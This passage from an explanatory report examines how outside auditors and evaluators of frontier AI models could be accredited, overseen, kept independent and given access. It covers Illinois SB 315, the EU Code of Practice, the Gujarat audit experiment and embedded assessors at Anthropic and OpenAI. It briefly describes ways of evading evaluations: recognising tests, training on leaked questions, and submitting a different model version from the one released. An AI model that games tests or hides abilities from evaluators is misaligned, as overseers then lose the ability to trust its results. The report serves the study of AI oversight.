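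Brundage and colleagues propose a more detailed scheme. Individuals would first qualify in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could then add specialities such as biosecurity or cybersecurity. Organisations could earn accreditation through their qualified staff and quality management systems. People without accreditation could still do limited jobs, such as technical analysis, but some clients, including governments buying AI services, might insist on an accredited organisation.

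Either version needs standards to check against, and these are still immature. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most standards for managing AI risk predate frontier AI, and the science is changing too quickly for a stable consensus. An accreditor could already check an evaluator's qualifications, security and record-keeping, but would have more trouble deciding whether the evaluator's test for a dangerous ability works. Evaluators might therefore earn accreditation for orderly paperwork, and clients might mistake it for proof that the results are right.

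### Who would audit the auditors

An accredited auditor can still do a bad job. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend quality standards for auditors "with consequences for failure", and suggest that AISIs review other auditors' work. They do not specify the penalties or who should impose them.

Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. It would set standards, inspect auditors and investigate failures, and could withdraw accreditation, impose fines or refer serious cases for enforcement. A government would give final approval to the standards. The body could pay more than a government agency, and so compete with AI companies for staff. One way to check an audit would be to give a second auditor the same access and see whether it reaches the same conclusion.

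This design allows private auditing to expand while preserving public authority. In the 2024 paper, by contrast, AISIs build their expertise by doing critical audits themselves. The two ideas are compatible, but an oversight body that never tests a model may gradually lose the ability to recognise a poor test. Brundage and colleagues also worry about capture, so they want many of the board's members to come from outside the AI and auditing industries. They also suggest that several governments share the power to appoint and remove members.

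Penalties could discourage auditors from taking the most important jobs. Auditors have far less money than the companies they examine, and they could be sued if an unfavourable report lowers a company's share price. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. They also warn against leaving nobody liable when a model causes harm.

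### What the law requires in Illinois and the EU

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of large frontier AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The governor signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026. From 2028, a company must hire an auditor every year if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A developer with a powerful model but little revenue would be exempt.

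The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* limits the audit to one section, which covers the company's safety framework, transparency reports and public statements about risk. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the audit does not check compliance with the whole law, as Levi and colleagues describe it. The Act does not require the auditor to test a model, so this is mainly a governance audit, which Stein and colleagues would also give to a private firm.

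However, the Act largely lacks the public oversight that they recommend. The company chooses and pays its auditor, within limits on financial ties. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier AI safety, but needs no accreditation. State officials receive the audit report with the company's redactions, which makes it harder for them to judge the auditor's work. Only developers face the Act's civil penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so a company might be penalized for hiring an unqualified auditor but the auditor would not be penalized under the Act.

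In the newspaper column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue that the Act describes a profession that does not exist. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but it is unclear what those are for frontier AI. The delay until 2028 gives private firms time to prepare, but the Act makes no public body responsible for accrediting them or writing the missing standards.

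The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers model tests more directly. Its safety chapter applies to the few companies with the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission could begin enforcing the rules from August 2026, including by demanding access to models.

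Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to use "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" in addition to their own testers, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the conditions in *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), evaluators need academic or professional expertise and must follow strict security and confidentiality rules. The summary does not list official accreditation as a qualification. Companies should give evaluators access that can include a model's internal activations and versions with the fewest safeguards.

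Stein and colleagues would assign these kinds of tests to a public body or its appointees, but under the Code the company finds the evaluator. They accept an auditor chosen by the company only when the risks are well understood and the test is standard, and neither is true of most tests for dangerous abilities. The Commission's power to demand access provides a public check, but to take the direct role that Stein and colleagues recommend, it would have to use that power and have staff who can test a model.

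The Code exempts a company from using an external evaluator if its model is comparable to one that has already proved safe, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. If the EU introduced strict compulsory accreditation now, fewer evaluators would qualify, and more companies might be able to use the second exemption to release models without an outside test. The voluntary accreditation that Thurnherr and colleagues propose would avoid this problem while the field is small.

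## How independent an assessor must be

An assessor can depend on an AI company for its selection and pay, for access to the model, and for the secrecy of its tests. Removing one of these dependencies doesn't remove the others. A university team with a government grant has no financial reason to please the company, but it still needs the company's permission to examine the model. If it sends its test questions through the company's servers, the company may also be able to read them.

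### Selection and pay

Stein and colleagues argue that the need for independence rises with criticality. For a familiar product with a standard test, a more independent auditor may not be worth the delay, because someone else can repeat the test and expose a lenient auditor. If the risk is poorly understood and the evidence is secret, hardly anyone can check the auditor's work, and a mistake could harm many people outside the company.

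Stein and colleagues recommend funding AI safety institutes and outside auditors with a mix of public money and industry fees, which would let companies contribute without choosing who gets the money.

Thurnherr and colleagues see a conflict of interest when private evaluators need repeat business from AI companies. They suggest that public bodies act as brokers when the public would bear most of the harm, as with catastrophic misuse. An AISI could negotiate access to a model on an evaluator's behalf. They expect this to make evaluators less dependent on company contracts, and it would let the AISI see those contracts and check that evaluators are testing for the right risks. But a company that admits the AISI only voluntarily can also refuse the evaluator it brings. And if the company still pays, the evaluator has a reason to protect that business. Brokering would therefore work best if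 the public body could demand access and had its own money to pay evaluators.

### The Gujarat experiment

There is experimental evidence that it matters who selects and pays an auditor, though it comes from pollution control. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), which Stein and colleagues cite, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution three times a year. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the estimated cost of doing one properly, which suggests that some auditors were not taking all the measurements.

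The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

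Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant meeting the pollution standard. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than much lower readings. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions.

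Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the result held when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's audits under one system with its audits under the other. The improvement therefore probably came from the change in incentives rather than from better auditors. This supports publicly appointing auditors, but it does not show that officials should do the audits themselves, since the auditors were private firms under both systems.

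Gujarat already had several safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors needed official certification, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports, but many still filed them. Accreditation and rotation may achieve little if the company still picks and pays the auditor and nobody checks the work.

Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each part of the new system contributed, and they warn that the results may not apply to other sectors. They argue that the parts depend on one another. A plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and repeat readings would have less effect if auditors could still win business by being lenient.

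Repeat checks would be harder in AI than in pollution testing. Two assessors can run the same benchmark on the same version of a model, just as two laboratories can measure the same pollutant with the same equipment. But two groups of biologists might honestly disagree about whether that model would help someone make a weapon. If an assessor's pay depended on agreeing with the checker, the assessor would have a reason to guess what the checker would say.

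Random assignment is also less practical in a small, specialised field. It could send Apollo Research, which concentrates on deception by AI models, to test for biological risks. A public body could instead choose among the assessors qualified for each test. Finally, the Gujarat regulator could fine plants or shut them down, which is presumably why more honest reports led to less pollution. More honest reports might not make AI models safer if nobody has the power to act on the reports.

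### Rules on financial stakes

Brundage and colleagues try to protect independence mainly through rules about financial ties. Lead auditors should hold no shares directly in the company they audit, and other team members should disclose any they hold. Audit firms should keep consulting separate from auditing, and people who move between an AI company and an auditor should observe a cooling-off period. Because experts are scarce, someone who has recently left an AI company might still do a narrow technical job under a lead auditor.

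Audit firms should also avoid depending heavily on one client. In other industries, the usual warning level is 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An auditor that worked only for five frontier AI companies would exceed both levels, because at least one client would provide 20% or more of its fees. Brundage and colleagues recognise that the limit for AI may have to be higher, or that auditors may need other kinds of clients.

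Private auditors who meet these rules could have deep access, including to a model's weights, even for the critical tests that Stein and colleagues would reserve for public bodies and their appointees. The two proposals differ less on the most demanding audits, which aim to detect even deliberate deception by a well-resourced company. Brundage and colleagues think these audits would probably need government involvement, partly for access to national security information.

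The two positions could also converge on who pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues accept that an auditor may go easy on a company to win future work, even if its fee does not depend on the result. They list other possible payers, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers and an industry-wide levy, but recommend none because there is little evidence on which works best. They wanted progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026. If a regulator both ran the fund and chose the auditors, Stein and colleagues would accept those auditors for critical tests because they would be publicly appointed. As long as companies choose and pay their auditors, Brundage and colleagues rely on rules to limit the conflict of interest that Stein and colleagues would avoid.

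### Access as a source of pressure

An assessor who takes no money from a company still needs access to its models. In 2023, the researchers Bucknall and Trager interviewed were often limited to what a public interface offered. Their report recommended letting trusted researchers fine-tune models and use stable versions of them. It also recommended giving them access to families of related models that differ in size or training, the probabilities behind a model's answers, and more information about how a model was trained.

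Those probabilities can save a lot of work. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of picking the right answer to a multiple-choice question. An assessor who sees the probabilities can read off that figure, while one who sees only the answers has to estimate it by asking repeatedly, and after 100 attempts the estimate still has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points.

Access had improved only a little by early 2025. According to Bucknall and colleagues, evaluators commonly used an interface that the developer ran. Some could send more queries than ordinary customers, pay less for them or fine-tune the model, but they mostly saw what customers saw. By January 2026, Brundage and colleagues could cite a few deeper reviews. In one, the non-profit evaluator METR read the unredacted version of a company's safety document so that it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable.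 Developers still negotiated each contract separately, and the public sometimes did not learn who the evaluator was.

Voluntary access gives the developer a lot of leverage over the evaluator. Bucknall and colleagues note that a developer who dislikes an evaluator's terms can refuse to work with them. Brundage and colleagues add that evaluators may feel pressure to soften their findings so that they can examine the next model. This pressure affects non-profits as well as commercial firms, and it would affect a government institute that had no legal right of access.

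To discourage companies from withholding evidence, Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company does so without good reason, as financial auditors can. A legal right of access would be stronger, but Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly designed requirement could leave the developer's model insecure.

### The mutual privacy problem

Evaluators also have reason to keep their test questions confidential. Questions about weapons or cyberattacks can be dangerous in themselves. And if test questions get into a model's training data, a high score may show only that the model has seen the answers. Bucknall and colleagues compare this risk to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software recognised the official test and made the cars run more cleanly during it. An AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when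 a test is happening and controls the system throughout.

They describe the conflict using sets of information. Let M be the developer, who owns the model, and E the evaluator:

- Pₘ is what the developer knows and wants to keep from the evaluator.
- Pₑ is what the evaluator knows and wants to keep from the developer.
- Rₑ is what the evaluator needs from the developer.
- Rₘ is what the developer needs from the evaluator.

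There is a privacy problem if Pₘ and Rₑ overlap, because the evaluator then needs something that the developer wants to keep private. An overlap between Pₑ and Rₘ creates the same problem in the other direction. The problem is mutual when both overlaps exist:

Pₘ ∩ Rₑ ≠ ∅ and Pₑ ∩ Rₘ ≠ ∅

(The paper's explanation in words of the first condition reverses the two parties, but its definitions give the meaning above.)

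Suppose an evaluator wants to look for hidden abilities by examining a model's weights, and has a secret set of test questions. The evaluator needs the weights and the developer wants to protect them, so they belong to both Rₑ and Pₘ. The developer also wants proof that the evaluator is doing only what they agreed. If the only available proof is a full record of the evaluator's activity, the developer needs to see the questions that the evaluator wants to keep secret, so the questions belong to both Rₘ and Pₑ.

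The example also shows how the problem might be solved. If the evaluator could run its analysis without seeing the weights, the first overlap would disappear. The second would disappear if a trusted third party could confirm that the evaluator had kept to the agreement, because the developer would no longer need the questions.

However, the definition does not cover one common case. When an evaluator uses the developer's interface, the questions pass through the developer's computers whether or not the developer needs them, so they can stop being secret even though Pₑ and Rₘ do not overlap. Some developers offer not to retain the data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. The creators of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, ran OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld their fully private set.

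Bucknall and colleagues consider three kinds of solution. A neutral intermediary could see both sides' secrets, but everyone would have to trust it and developers would have to give up some control. Cryptography can prove some facts about a model without revealing its weights, though existing work mostly protects the developer. Secure hardware could run the test in a sealed part of a chip that hides the weights from the evaluator and the questions from the developer. An early demonstration did this only for benchmarks and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK institute have since tested software from the non-profit OpenMined on secure chips, but only with small models not in commercial use.

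Even with a perfectly sealed test, the model tested may not be the one the public uses. A developer could submit a cautious version for testing and release a more useful, less cautious one. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version a unique identifier, which need not reveal anything about how the model works. Cryptographic proof that the tested and released versions match may take longer to develop.

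### The case for working with the developer

Limiting the developer's involvement can make a test worse. After the organisation now called METR examined one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic's staff said they could have helped METR find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about its methods. In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, made a broader case for cooperation, presenting third-party assessment as a complement to companies' internal work.

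Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but reply that a developer can share this knowledge by giving the evaluator more information and access, without seeing the evaluator's tests. They think greater independence may be worth the time an evaluator might waste rediscovering what the developer already knows. The word "complement" also leaves open what happens when the two assessments disagree. An outside assessor who can only add to the company's analysis is much less useful to the public than one who can publicly contradict it.

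### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two arrangements from late 2026 give outside assessors much deeper access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

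Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The METR staff have similar access but lack the examiners' authority, because bank examiners work for a regulator and a bank cannot refuse them. Anthropic and OpenAI chose whom to admit, so by the standard of Stein and colleagues these are auditee-selected assessors doing work that is often critical. They would be auditee-selected even if they took no payment. Brundage and colleagues say that assessors in general are funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from AI companies.

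METR's first results suggest that an assessor chosen by a company can still criticise it. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also said publicly that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

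But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may well be a good reason, since the evidence concerned ways of speeding up AI research. Still, readers can see METR's conclusion but cannot check much of the reasoning behind it. They have to trust METR, which makes it more important that METR does not depend on Anthropic's goodwill.

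Brundage and colleagues recommend that regulators receive unredacted reports in some cases, and that an arbitrator settle disputes about redactions. Either measure would let someone other than the company decide whether a passage was too sensitive to publish.

Because OpenAI uses four organisations, it relies less on the judgement of any one of them. But an agreed scope can prevent an assessor from examining a problem that nobody expected, and a delay could postpone a warning until after a model's release. Assessors who work inside a company may also find it harder to keep their tests secret from it, especially if they use its computers. These arrangements have done much more to improve access than to reduce the other two kinds of dependence.

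### What remains unsolved

Ziosi and colleagues describe many supposedly external audits as hybrids, in which the developer selects and pays the assessor, sets the scope and may be able to block publication. These conditions can also favour quick numerical tests over slower studies of how a system affects people, so even an honest audit can miss important harms.

The remedies the Initiative collects for assessors' dependence on companies include pooled funding, a legal right to publish critical findings, and lists of auditors whom a regulator assigns in rotation. Legal protection could also stop a company from suing good-faith evaluators or suspending their accounts. It is still unclear who would enforce these measures and why companies would accept them. Only a few organisations have the expertise and computing power for rigorous assessments, so even a system that freed assessors from the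 companies could concentrate a great deal of power in them.

Ziosi and colleagues say experts have not agreed on how to give assessors enough access while protecting the developer's secrets. On independence, they say the principles are agreed but have not been put into practice. The Gujarat experiment partly supports that view, since it shows that a regulator can get more honest reports by changing who selects and pays auditors. But there is still no agreement on who should pay AI assessors, so there may be more agreement on the principle of independence than on how to achieve it.
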